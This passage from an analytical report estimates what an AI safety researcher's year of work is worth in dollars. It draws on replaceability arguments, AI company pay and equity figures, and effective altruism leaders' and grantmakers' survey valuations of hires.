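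80,000 Hours doesn't know which distribution is right. It suspects that research output varies a lot at the top, but warns that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate this. Employers also misjudge candidates, and adding such errors to the model shrank the gaps. In the 2020 conversation, Todd guessed that a top candidate might have twice the impact of the marginal one, so replaceability would at most halve the difference she makes. Employers' survey answers about their first and second choices also suggest large gaps, though an employer never sees how the second choice would have done.

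The reply is stronger for single senior posts than for large junior intakes. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the top two. When MATS picks 120 fellows from 2,200 applicants, the first person it rejects is probably almost as good as the last it accepts. A nonprofit looking for someone to lead a research program, however, may have no second choice worth hiring.

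Todd's other reply is that if the invented researcher takes a post that someone equally good and equally motivated wanted, that person can do something else useful. The same reasoning applies when she leaves a post, because her replacement might otherwise have done other useful work. In the earlier example, where her research was worth $1 million a year and her replacement was 70 percent as good, the field lost only $300,000 a year because the replacement came from outside it. If the replacement is already doing safety research worth $600,000 a year at another nonprofit, which then can't refill the post, the loss is $900,000 a year. Hiring within the field can pass the vacancy from one group to the next until someone joins from outside or a post stays empty.

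This works only if the displaced candidate has other useful work to do. Koehler and colleagues concede that when good posts are scarce, the runner-up may do something much less valuable, such as donating part of an ordinary salary. Many junior candidates seem to be in this position in 2026, because so many people are finishing fellowships and there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* likewise argues that moving into a heavily contested role can do less good than it appears to. An additional junior applicant may therefore add little research at present. Senior researchers who can supervise others are hard to replace, and they allow some of the waiting juniors to be employed.

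## What the researcher could earn at an AI company

Employment cost and replacement cost both leave out what the researcher could be doing instead. The invented researcher earns $150,000 at the nonprofit and could earn $1.2 million at an AI company. She therefore gives up $1.05 million a year before tax by staying, which is three and a half times the roughly $300,000 the nonprofit spends to employ her.

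### Forgone pay as a hidden donation

Suppose the nonprofit paid her the full $1.2 million a year and she donated $1.05 million of it back. Ignoring tax, her income, the nonprofit's money for everything else, and the research would all be the same as now, but the accounts would show a $1.05 million annual donation. Her forgone pay is in effect a hidden donation of that size, which an estimate based on employment cost leaves out.

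The amount to add for her time depends on what the total already includes. If it includes the grant that pays for her employment, the amount to add is her forgone pay of $1.05 million, which brings her year to $1.35 million. If it includes nothing for her, her time alone is worth $1.2 million by this method. Forgone pay alone can't measure the value of a researcher's time, because a safety researcher who already earns $1.2 million at an AI company, and couldn't earn more elsewhere, forgoes nothing. Adding actual pay to forgone pay gives $1.2 million for both researchers.

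The sum also stays the same when nonprofits raise their salaries, while employment cost rises. If METR hired her at $450,000, her employer would pay $300,000 more and her hidden donation would shrink by $300,000.

### Pay, donations and output

For the invented researcher, the pay she gives up, the donations she could have made, and what society loses because she isn't at the company are quite different amounts, though they are easy to confuse.

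| What is given up each year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $1.05 million |
| Take-home pay | $520,000 |
| Donations, with tax relief | $808,000 |
| Output at the company, if it is worth what the company would pay her | $1.2 million |

By a rough calculation, a single person in California keeps about $620,000 of a $1.2 million salary after tax and about $100,000 of a $150,000 one. Staying at the nonprofit therefore costs the researcher about $520,000 a year. The other $530,000 of the $1.05 million pay gap is income and payroll tax that governments would have collected, so taxpayers make about half of the hidden donation.

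The donations matter because she could take the company's job in order to give money away, known as earning to give. If she kept living on $100,000 a year, she could donate $520,000 a year from her take-home pay, and tax relief would let her give more. US donors can deduct cash gifts to most charities up to 60 percent of their income, or $720,000 in her case. If each deducted dollar saves her 40 cents in federal and state tax, she gets back $288,000 and can give $808,000. If she spent $200,000 a year on herself, she could still give $700,000.

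Some employers match their staff's donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation matching program in that quarter. That is nearly $380,000 per employee, and more than the company spent on employing them. If the invented researcher's company matched her $808,000 one for one, charities would receive $1.6 million a year, more than her salary. Matching programs usually have caps, though, and the match only counts as extra money if the company wouldn't have given it to charity anyway.

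In the earlier example where her research was worth $1 million a year in donations and nobody could replace her, tax relief wouldn't be enough to persuade her to join the company, but a full match would.

The output that society loses is the hardest of these amounts to estimate. The textbook argument is that competition pushes pay toward what a worker adds to the company's revenue. A company that paid much less would lose her to a rival, and one that paid much more would lose money on her. If that is right, her year at the company would produce about $1.2 million of value. The figure is before tax because the value she produces includes the part she pays in taxes.

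Pay can be too low as a measure of output because customers often get more from a product than they pay for it. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and no employee's pay includes what customers gained from that. Pay can also be too high as a measure. If the researcher mainly helped her company win customers from a rival with a similar product, much of the revenue she brought in would be revenue the rival had lost.

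Average revenue per employee is a poor guide to what a researcher could earn. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, gives $6.6 million a year for Anthropic and estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. Staff costs were only 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The revenue also depends on an enormous amount of computing, and hiring one more researcher wouldn't bring in another $6.6 million.

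### What AI companies pay

An offer of $1.2 million is close to what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. In a November 2026 update to the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation for the third quarter, including wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock awards. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives this as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. Stock made up $1.07 billion of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The average employee therefore costs about $475,000 a year in cash and benefits and $808,000 in stock.

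This figure is an average over all 5,300 employees, in all jobs, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical employee gets. It also divides the quarter's cost by the number of staff at the end of September, although Anthropic had fewer people for most of the quarter because its staff had grown fivefold since the end of 2024. If staff numbers grew at a steady rate, they averaged about 4,700 over the quarter, and each person cost about $1.4 million at an annual rate. The cost per person seems to have been even higher earlier in the year. The company spent $4.8 billion on staff in the nine months to the end of September, so the first two quarters averaged $1.55 billion each, with a much smaller staff.

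The stock figure could rise a lot. Under accounting rules, a company generally values a stock award on the day of the grant and spreads the cost over the time the employee must stay to receive it. At the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of cost, or $6.1 million per employee, for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. If the company records that cost evenly over four years, it will be $1.5 million per employee per year, nearly twice the third-quarter rate for all stock. An average year's work would then cost about $2 million.

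OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, or about $3 million each at $1.30 to the pound. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, splits most of this into £87 million of pay and £168 million of shares. The average researcher there probably gets more than £2.3 million, because the London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, and AI researchers are paid the most.

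The year before, the average was £1.1 million. A jump like this distorts estimates of neglectedness that are based on forgone pay, just as rising nonprofit salaries distort those based on employment cost.

Google and Meta publish figures that are harder to compare. For 2024, Google's parent company Alphabet reported median pay of about $332,000, and Meta about $417,000. A median doesn't show how much the best-paid people get, and these two cover tens of thousands of staff who don't work on AI models. At the other extreme, Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion, and who left after a year. Packages like this usually run for several years and depend on the person staying, so the headline figure isn't a yearly wage, and the person may not receive all of it. They are also far too rare to be a good guide to what an ordinary researcher could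 earn.

AI companies don't publish average pay for their safety staff, so there is less evidence on safety jobs. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 plus equity. That is a senior job, and most safety researchers presumably have lower base salaries. METR's salaries are indirect evidence, because they are meant to be competitive with the top labs. Anthropic spends an average of $475,000 per employee on cash pay and benefits, which is within METR's range for evaluation staff. So most of the pay that someone at METR gives up is probably stock. The invented researcher, who earns $150,000, also gives up a good deal of cash.

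### Why $44 million of equity is not a wage

Anthropic (2026) set the price for its public offering at $83 a share. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that employees held an estimated $232 billion at that price, or roughly $44 million each. If $44 million were used as the price of a researcher-year, it would be more than 30 times the invented researcher's offer.

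EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) adds the 1.77 billion shares that staff have options to buy to the 1.03 billion promised as restricted stock units, multiplies the total by $83 and divides by 5,300. The result is before tax and before the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to use their options. It also doesn't describe anyone's actual holding. Fore cites a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more.

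Most of this wealth comes from the rise in the share price. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally what the share was worth when the company granted the option. The average price for Anthropic's options is $2.91. Someone who received options on $100,000 of stock at that price could now pay $100,000 for about 34,400 shares worth $2.85 million, a gain of $2.75 million. The company did not offer that gain as pay for a year's work. The gain depended on the company's growth, which was uncertain when it granted the options.

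Someone who joins today gets stock at today's price, so a $100,000 award is worth $100,000 when she receives it, though it could multiply again or lose most of its value. If the invented researcher's offer includes stock, the $1.2 million already counts it at its current value. Adding $44 million would credit her with growth that happened before she joined. The $44 million also built up over several years, while valuing a researcher-year requires a yearly figure.

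Leaving an AI company, however, can cost a researcher several times as much as turning down an offer from one. When the shares began trading, employees still had to stay at the company to receive the restricted stock units in the calculation. At $83 a share, those units were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. An employee with an average holding who left for a nonprofit would normally lose all of it. If she would otherwise have received it over four years, leaving would cost her $4 million a year on top of her other pay.

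The stock she has already earned, by contrast, may make a nonprofit salary much easier to accept once she has sold some of it. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings. An employee who has sold a few million dollars' worth would forgo just as much pay by moving to a nonprofit, but she would miss it less.

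### Researchers without a million-dollar offer

Using $1.2 million for every researcher assumes that they all have an offer like the hypothetical one. Nobody seems to have counted how many do. METR's rising salaries suggest that a fair number of experienced researchers could move to an AI company. Most of the junior candidates waiting for a first research job couldn't, since they would otherwise have less reason to wait. The table assumes that anyone without such an offer could earn $250,000 in an ordinary technical job.

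| Share of researchers with a $1.2 million offer | Average alternative pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | $297,500 |
| 20% | $440,000 |
| 50% | $725,000 |
| 100% | $1.2 million |

The share makes a large difference to the total. The first section valued 250 FTEs outside grant figures at $1.2 million each, or $300 million in total. About 110 of them work at AI companies, where that price is plausible. If the other 140 could earn $250,000 elsewhere, the total falls to $167 million.

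Her sacrifice is also smaller than the gap between her salary and the offer. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared several job offers made to the same young biologists, which largely removes the problem that better scientists get better offers of every kind. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered roughly a quarter less. If the invented researcher would give up a quarter of $1.2 million for the same freedom, then that freedom is worth $300,000 to her, and her real sacrifice is $750,000.

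Biologists' willingness to give up a quarter of their salary is weak evidence of what someone offered $1.2 million would give up. AI companies' offers may also include such a discount. Fore reports that Anthropic increasingly tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money, so its offers may be lower than what a less scrupulous or less interesting employer would have to pay. How much the researcher enjoys her work affects her own sacrifice, but not what she would have produced at the company.

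### When the alternative job does harm

A more serious objection is that pay reflects commercial value, which can be very different from value to society. If the company would have her speed up the development of dangerous AI, society may lose much less than $1.2 million when she turns the job down, or may even gain. The cost to society of keeping her at the nonprofit is

C = w + b − h,

where w is the pay she would get at the company, b is any benefit to other people that her pay doesn't reflect, and h is the expected harm to other people. If h is larger than w + b, then C is negative, and society is better off without her at the company even if her research at the nonprofit is worthless.

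Even a small harm could make C negative. Suppose one more year before dangerous AI systems arrive would be worth $1 trillion, or about 1 percent of the world's yearly output. One minute of delay is then worth about $1.9 million. If a year of her work at the company would bring those systems forward by a minute, and b is zero, C is $1.2 million minus $1.9 million, or −$700,000. If it would bring them forward by only ten seconds, h is about $320,000 and C is still $880,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people with different views about AI companies can put almost any value on h.

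Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic itself told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) the core of the business plan. Neither point shows how much one more employee would add to the danger. If she joined the company's safety team, she might reduce it. She would still be doing safety research, so the field would lose only the difference between what she could do in the two places.

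If she turns the company down, it will probably hire someone else. Suppose that person would do 95 percent of what she would have done, both good and bad. Her refusal then prevents only 5 percent of the harm and loses only 5 percent of the output, so C goes from −$700,000 to −$35,000. But if the other person leaves a harmless job where he produced $400,000 a year, society loses that as well, and C becomes $365,000. So her staying at the nonprofit can cost society something even if the work at the company is harmful, because the company hires someone else away from useful work.

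A simpler reply is that economists normally value the time a project uses at the market wage, because that is what other employers would pay for it. The wage measures the resources a project draws away from other uses, whether or not those uses are good. Neglectedness estimates treat money the same way. A $1 million grant counts as $1 million even if the donor would otherwise have invested it in a tobacco company, and nobody subtracts the harm the investment would have done. Making that correction for researchers but not for grants would leave the two in different units.

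This reply works for counting resources, but less well for judging whether society is better off with the researcher at the nonprofit. Economists do correct market prices to answer such questions, for example by adding the damage from pollution to the cost of coal power. But the damage from a ton of coal smoke is much easier to estimate than the damage from a year of one person's work at an AI company.

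## What organization leaders say a hire is worth in donations

Pay at an AI company reflects what the invented researcher is worth to the company. To learn what she is worth to a nonprofit, one can ask nonprofit leaders how much extra money they would accept in place of a member of staff. Their answer is already in donations, the unit that the rest of a neglectedness estimate uses. The main weakness is that none of the leaders in the surveys below actually had to give up a hire or turn down a donation.

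The best-known estimates come from leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its main causes include AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) surveyed 38 people, most of them at a leaders' meeting in Oakland that August. It asked what sum would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for a further three years. The following summer, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 people in a similar way, asking them to imagine the hire having "to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years." The words "or anyone" matter because a researcher who leaves for a similar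 group is a loss to her employer but not to the field.

| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

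At least one later summary gives the 2018 medians, $450,000 and $3 million, as averages. The means are more than twice as high, but they are a poor guide to what a typical leader thinks because a few very large answers dominate them. The original 2017 article gives a mean of $7.6 million for senior hires that year, slightly below the figure in the table, and $3.6 million without one outlier. With 24 answers, that outlier must have been about $100 million. For junior hires in 2017, the mean was higher than the 90th percentile.

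The senior median tripled between the two years, although 80,000 Hours called the answers very similar. The change in wording may have contributed, since losing someone who already works for you usually feels worse than getting them three years late. Some respondents had also probably read the first year's results. The median can also change a lot by chance, because there were only about 25 answers a year and they varied widely. In 2018, the 90th percentile was more than fifty times the 10th.

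The figures are only indirect evidence about AI safety researchers. Respondents worked at charity evaluators, animal welfare groups, grantmakers, a rationality training center and 80,000 Hours itself. About seven of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from organizations where AI research was a main activity, such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. The typical senior hires that respondents had in mind were directors and founders. The typical junior hires were research assistants, events organizers, administrators and web developers, so an answer of $450,000 might well refer to someone who organizes conferences.

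In the 2018 survey, eighteen people said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, the mean was $3.29 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. For someone able to join an AI strategy team, the median was $1.43 million.

These sums are for a whole career, not three years of work, but the first three years may account for most of the value. In the same survey, the median respondent would have traded one good hire now for two equally good hires two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41 percent a year. At that rate, the first three years hold about 65 percent of the value of a long career. 80,000 Hours has serious doubts about this discount rate, partly because some respondents gave the second hire little value,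 saying their organization needed only one person with those skills.

It is also unclear what respondents thought the money would otherwise fund. Some may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would cut that year's grants to similar work, and others that it would give up its least useful grant, perhaps one for global health thirty years later. Anyone who assumed the latter would name a much larger sum for the same researcher.

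For the invented researcher, the three-year medians from 2018 come to $150,000 a year if she counts as a junior hire and $1 million a year if she counts as a senior one. Strictly, these amounts are her surplus, the value of her work beyond the roughly $300,000 a year the nonprofit spends on her. The nonprofit would save that money if she stopped working, so a leader who would want another $150,000 to make up for losing her values her work at about $450,000 a year. A leader who forgot about the saving would have meant that her work was worth $150,000 a year in total.

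### Why the organizations hired slowly

If these answers are right, the organizations should have been hiring as fast as they could, but readers pointed out that they weren't. They took on perhaps 30 to 50 people in the year before the second survey and turned away applicants who looked well qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in a forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018).

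Its main point was that leaders had put a value on people who had already worked out. A future hire still has to be found, trained and trusted, and may turn out badly. Suppose half of new hires do well and bring a surplus of $450,000 over three years, the other half cost $150,000 more than they contribute, and each hiring round costs $150,000. The average round is then worth

0.5 × $450,000 − 0.5 × $150,000 − $150,000 = $0.

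A leader in this position could truthfully say the last good hire was worth $450,000 and still have no reason to look for another.

Small organizations also have trouble absorbing new staff. Most of those in the survey had fewer than 30 people, and a team that size can train only a few newcomers at a time. An organization with two places a year may care a great deal about who fills them and still reject the third-best applicant, however good. 80,000 Hours added that one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones, which makes managers cautious.

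The 2017 survey included a question about offering more money to attract more people. One leader guessed that raising salaries by 50 percent would bring in about 10 percent more hires. Existing staff would want the raise too, so total costs would go up by about 30 percent. For a nonprofit that has ten staff who cost $300,000 each and hires two people a year, the raise would cost $900,000 a year and bring one extra hire every five years, or $4.5 million per extra hire. The same leader thought existing staff might become 5 to 10 percent more productive. If that is worth $150,000 to $300,000 a year, the cost per extra hire is still at least $3 million. On these guesses, a nonprofit could value a senior hire at nearly $3 million and be right not to raise salaries.

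Other leaders doubted that money would help at all. One wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist," and another thought the bottleneck was learning to trust and train people who could eventually do the work.

A commenter called Alex objected that if hiring takes so much of managers' time, someone choosing between a job at one of these organizations and donating to it should subtract the value of that time from the value of taking the job. A donation doesn't use up managers' time. In Alex's example, a new hire produces $1 million, but the managers could have produced $950,000 in the time they spend on the hire. The hire then adds only $50,000, and many people could donate more than that. 80,000 Hours agreed that the time hiring takes is a reason to donate instead, but expected that leaders had already allowed for some of it in their figures. Alex was skeptical, having found that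 leaders lowered their figures or added caveats when pressed.

The time spent on the hiring round alone wouldn't change the figures much. If a round takes one month of a senior person's time, and that month is worth five months of a junior person's, the round uses the equivalent of 5 of the 36 months a junior hire works in three years, or 14 percent. Managing the new hire afterward takes far more time. Nobody knows how many respondents remembered to subtract that time, so accounting for Alex's objection could reduce the survey figures by a little or by most of their value.

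Another commenter suggested that the shortage was of senior people, and that there were already too many capable junior candidates for managers to supervise. AI safety employers told MATS much the same in late 2025.

### Four explanations for the high figures

Slow hiring only partly explained the figures, which still seemed too high. In 2019, 80,000 Hours examined possible reasons in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* and thought the leaders' answers weren't absurd on their face. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year, or $4 million per person. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could add millions of dollars of value over three years. This reasoning applies to GiveWell because it directs other people's money, which few AI safety researchers do.

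**The leaders may be wrong.** 80,000 Hours thinks this is quite likely, since most of them seem to have answered within a couple of minutes. They could have misjudged what they would do, and might well take $3 million if someone really offered it. They could also be right about what they would do but wrong about what the hire contributes. A vacancy is easier to picture than how the team would adapt or everything it could do with the money. Leaders may also want their recruiting to look good. Other errors would make their estimates too low. Leaders who depend on donors won't enjoy suggesting that donations achieve little, and a quick estimate can easily miss that a junior hire may later become a manager and make further hiring possible.

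One candidate may be much better than the next. In the worked example, each hire takes a tenth of a manager's time, which the organization values at $100,000 a year.

| Candidate | Output per year | Output minus management time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 |

Applicant A produces only 36 percent more than B but has five times the net value, and C isn't worth hiring. This helps explain how an organization can be delighted with one applicant and reject another who is nearly as productive.

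The example explains answers in the millions less well. The factor of five depends on the management cost being close to B's output. If management cost $50,000, A would be worth only 1.7 times as much as B. At either management cost, A is worth $40,000 a year more than B, or $120,000 over three years. For the same 36 percent difference in output to be worth $3 million over three years, A would have to produce $3.75 million a year and B $2.75 million. So the example can explain the senior median only if senior staff already produce several million dollars of value a year, which is what the skeptics doubt.

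**The organization may have little use for more money.** Suppose a hire's surplus is worth V in a funder's other grants, and an extra dollar to the organization is worth m of a dollar in those grants. The leader should then ask for

X = V / m.

If a nonprofit can already raise whatever it needs, m might be 0.2, and its leader would say that a hire worth $600,000 to the funder is worth $3 million in donations. The leaders did say that people were scarcer than money. Asked how much each shortage held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4, they rated talent 2.8 and funding 1.5. In 2017 they thought that doubling their funding would let them do 28 percent more good, and doubling their pool of applicants 49 percent more. Those two averages give more weight to larger organizations.

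Leaders with nothing useful to buy could pass the money on to another group, and those who considered this would name a smaller sum. 80,000 Hours suspects that many didn't consider it. If so, their answers can't be used directly in an estimate of the field's resources, because such an estimate counts grants at full value. In the example, the $3 million would be worth only $600,000 in other grants.

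**Keeping a recent hire saves the cost of finding another.** 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hiring round that takes a month of senior staff time, worth $100,000. The budget for replacing the hypothetical researcher came to $145,000 without a trial and $191,000 with one. That would be 32 to 42 percent of the 2018 median for a junior hire, but only about 5 or 6 percent of the median for a senior hire.

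Moderate amounts of the last three can combine to produce a very large answer. Suppose the invented researcher does $100,000 a year more good than whoever would replace her, so that keeping her for three years is worth $300,000. Suppose also that keeping her saves the nonprofit a $150,000 hiring round, and that an extra dollar is worth only 20 cents to it. Her boss could then ask for $450,000 / 0.2, or $2.25 million, without making a mistake, even though the field would lose only $300,000 worth of research if someone replaced her.

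80,000 Hours couldn't tell how much each explanation contributed. It still took the surveys as evidence that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly more than a six-figure donation every year, but it advised people not to rely on the precise numbers when choosing a career.

80,000 Hours also drafted a better question. In it, a genie offers a leader either a new applicant or a sum of money. The applicant is as far ahead of the next-best candidate as the leader's last hire seemed to be before starting work, and the money goes to whichever organizations the leader thinks would use it best. This wording accounts for the next-best candidate, removes the benefit of hindsight and allows for organizations that don't need more money. It also compares two gains, whereas the 2018 version compared a gain with a loss. But 80,000 Hours admitted that a question with this many conditions is hard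 to answer by intuition.

### The 2024 survey

*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports a later survey, with simpler questions, of 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran the survey with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement.

Leaders imagined a typical hiring round and estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, or for leaving the post empty. They also estimated how much money the whole community would need, for instance in a major funder's account, to benefit as much as it would from gaining a person with the lifetime potential of a typical hire.

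| What the money makes up for | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice instead of first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Empty post | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| Not gaining the person for the community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

The medians for hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first were $50,000 and $225,000, according to a comment under Ball (2025), *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'*. Moss and Sleegers prefer means for judging what many hires are worth in total, but warn that a mean can be far above the value of a typical hire. The highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Some of that range is real variation between organizations, since a large one may gain much more from a hire than a small one.

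The values for an empty post are far below the 2018 means of $1.05 million and $7.4 million, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that leaders had changed their minds. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, during which that person couldn't work for anyone, and it made no allowance for a replacement. The new questions about hiring rounds don't specify a period. One leader may have had two years in mind and another six, so converting these answers into a yearly value requires guessing.

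Money may also have become more useful to these organizations. In 2024, leaders said their organizations could take in a median of $5 million more over the next year before an extra dollar became half as cost-effective as it was then. If a nonprofit has good uses for more money, m in the formula is closer to 1, and its leader will accept a smaller donation in place of a hire.

#### First and second choices

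The 2024 answers don't fit the 2019 worked example very well, in which B had only a fifth of A's net value. Going by the means in the 2024 survey, the first choice's advantage was about a third of the value of filling the post, so the second choice would have provided the other two thirds. Moss and Sleegers also found that the median ratio between each leader's two answers was about 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which would leave the second choice with about 80 and 75 percent of the value, respectively. The leaders apparently saw a much smaller difference between candidates in a typical hiring round than the fivefold one in the 2019 example.

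Even a third may be too high. A commenter under Ball's post pointed out that, taken literally, it means the first choice working about two thirds of full time is as good as the second choice working full time, at the same total cost. The commenter thought that might be true of a few jobs but not of most, partly because hiring tests are noisy. Even the SAT, the American college admission test, can't reliably identify the best student in a large group, and most hiring processes are probably less reliable, so the top candidate's lead may be partly luck.

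A job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill, so the number of applicants doesn't show how good the second choice is. Ball applied for about 25 jobs, each of which attracted hundreds of people, and one attracted more than 1,200. A commenter replied that most of those 1,200 applications were probably nonsense or took almost no effort. Another, who recruits for animal charities, said that employers had to readvertise 18 percent of about 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5 percent of other jobs. Most of these jobs weren't in research, though, and there seem to be no similar figures for AI safety.

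The median leader valued hiring a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000 more than leaving the post empty. Moss and Sleegers note that this is close to what a hire costs once management and taxes are added to the salary, so hiring the second choice may often not be worth it.

That would follow if the $95,000 were the total value of the hire's work. But an organization that leaves a post empty keeps the salary, so the sum that makes up for the empty post should already have the salary subtracted. On that reading, the second choice is worth $95,000 more than the hire costs, and the organization should make the hire. The two readings give very different prices for the invented researcher. Suppose her boss gave the mean junior answer of $272,000 and was thinking of one year. Her work would be worth $272,000 on the first reading, slightly less than she costs, and $572,000 on the second.

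#### Lifetime values

The values for gaining a person are the hardest to believe. A reader, Vasco Grilo, compared them with the value of hiring the first choice over the second, which is all an organization loses if it can hire its second choice. In the published means, a junior person's lifetime is worth 23 times this difference and a senior person's 16 times, but few people have that many jobs. Moss replied that the right comparison was with an empty post, which made the typical ratio only about 5. That is a believable number of jobs, especially if people become more useful as they gain experience.

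The reply is fair if the post would stay empty without that person. Grilo answered that, outside a few senior posts, people are usually replaceable because the organization would have hired someone else.

The lifetime values also imply very high returns to recruitment. By Moss and Sleegers' arithmetic, a project that recruits one person a year as good as a typical junior hire would seem to justify a budget of $2 million, though they caution that risk and other uses of the money could lower this. The middle estimates of AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher were $12,000 to $30,000. If each researcher were worth $2 million, the camp would return roughly 70 to 170 times its cost. It's more likely that many of its new researchers aren't yet as good as a typical hire or can't find a post, and that the $2 million is too high.

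#### How far to trust the answers

Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered outreach, spending rates and the ideal size of the movement. Several said afterward they would have liked more time. One of them, Jessica McCurdy, found the survey very hard and said many others had too. Another, Patrick Gruban, was especially wary of the dollar values for talent and would have preferred a working group to spend time on them. Moss and Sleegers themselves say the answers may partly reflect confusion or error.

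Moss doubts that confusion explains the high values, because leaders have given them for years in response to differently worded questions. If the answers are misleading, Moss suspects that leaders are saying what sounds good (social desirability bias). A leader who said a typical hire was worth less than their salary would be admitting to bad management and insulting the staff, and better wording wouldn't remove that pressure.

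The sample is no closer to AI safety research than the earlier ones. The organizers had invited people mainly to discuss the movement's branding and funding, and respondents rated leadership and management above most technical skills. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter survey to about 100 other organizations. Only seven people replied, and answers from the five who estimated the value of a hire did not suggest that values were lower at those organizations.

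The forum met again in 2025, but nobody seems to have published new valuations of hires from that meeting, or from any other group of leaders in 2026. The leaders' latest answers are therefore two years old and come from before the sharp rise in pay at nonprofits such as METR. Friedrich (2025) proposed in *More Sharing of Top Candidates*, written for the 2025 meeting, that organizations pass their strongest unsuccessful applicants on to one another, which would reduce the field's loss when a good second choice is turned down.

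## What grantmakers and other experts say a researcher is worth

Most of the leaders in those surveys worked outside AI safety, and none had to act on their answers. AI safety grantmakers have to decide whether to fund a researcher or spend the money on something else whenever someone applies for a year's stipend. Some have put a dollar figure on a researcher's work, and their grants show what they paid.

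### An informal survey

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare possible results of a grant, such as a new AI journalist or a better AI policy in the United States. According to *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 61 people answered. Alexander discarded 11 responses, mostly for failing a comprehension question at the start, and kept 50.

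Respondents measured value in units of a program like MATS graduating one extra technical alignment researcher of typical quality, because a dollar can mean very different things to people with very different budgets. One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with good values. The median answer was that this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander rounded the figure to $100,000, warned that the estimates varied widely, and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point. Splitting respondents into policy and technical people, or giving more weight to the experienced ones, barely changed the results.

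It isn't clear how many years of work the $125,000 covers. One reader asked whether items with no stated duration meant a whole career. Suppose they did, and that the invented researcher would work for ten years. If $125,000 were the total value of her work, it would cover only five months of her employment cost, and no nonprofit should hire her. The figure makes more sense as a surplus over what her employers spend. Ignoring discounting, they would spend $3 million over the ten years, and her work would be worth $3.125 million.

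The price also assumes that a smart grantmaker would spend the money, which makes each dollar worth more than a dollar of ordinary donations. A respondent who thought that such a grantmaker would spend money twice as well as an average funder should have named half the sum they would have named for an ordinary donation. That respondent's $125,000 would be worth $250,000 in ordinary donations.

Some of the other median answers are hard to believe. For example, they put the value of improving US AI policy by five percentage points at 65 researchers, or $8.1 million. One commenter called this far too low, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Respondents may also have interpreted "five percentage points"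 differently. These doubts don't show that the dollar value for a researcher is wrong, but that value came from the same quick comparisons.

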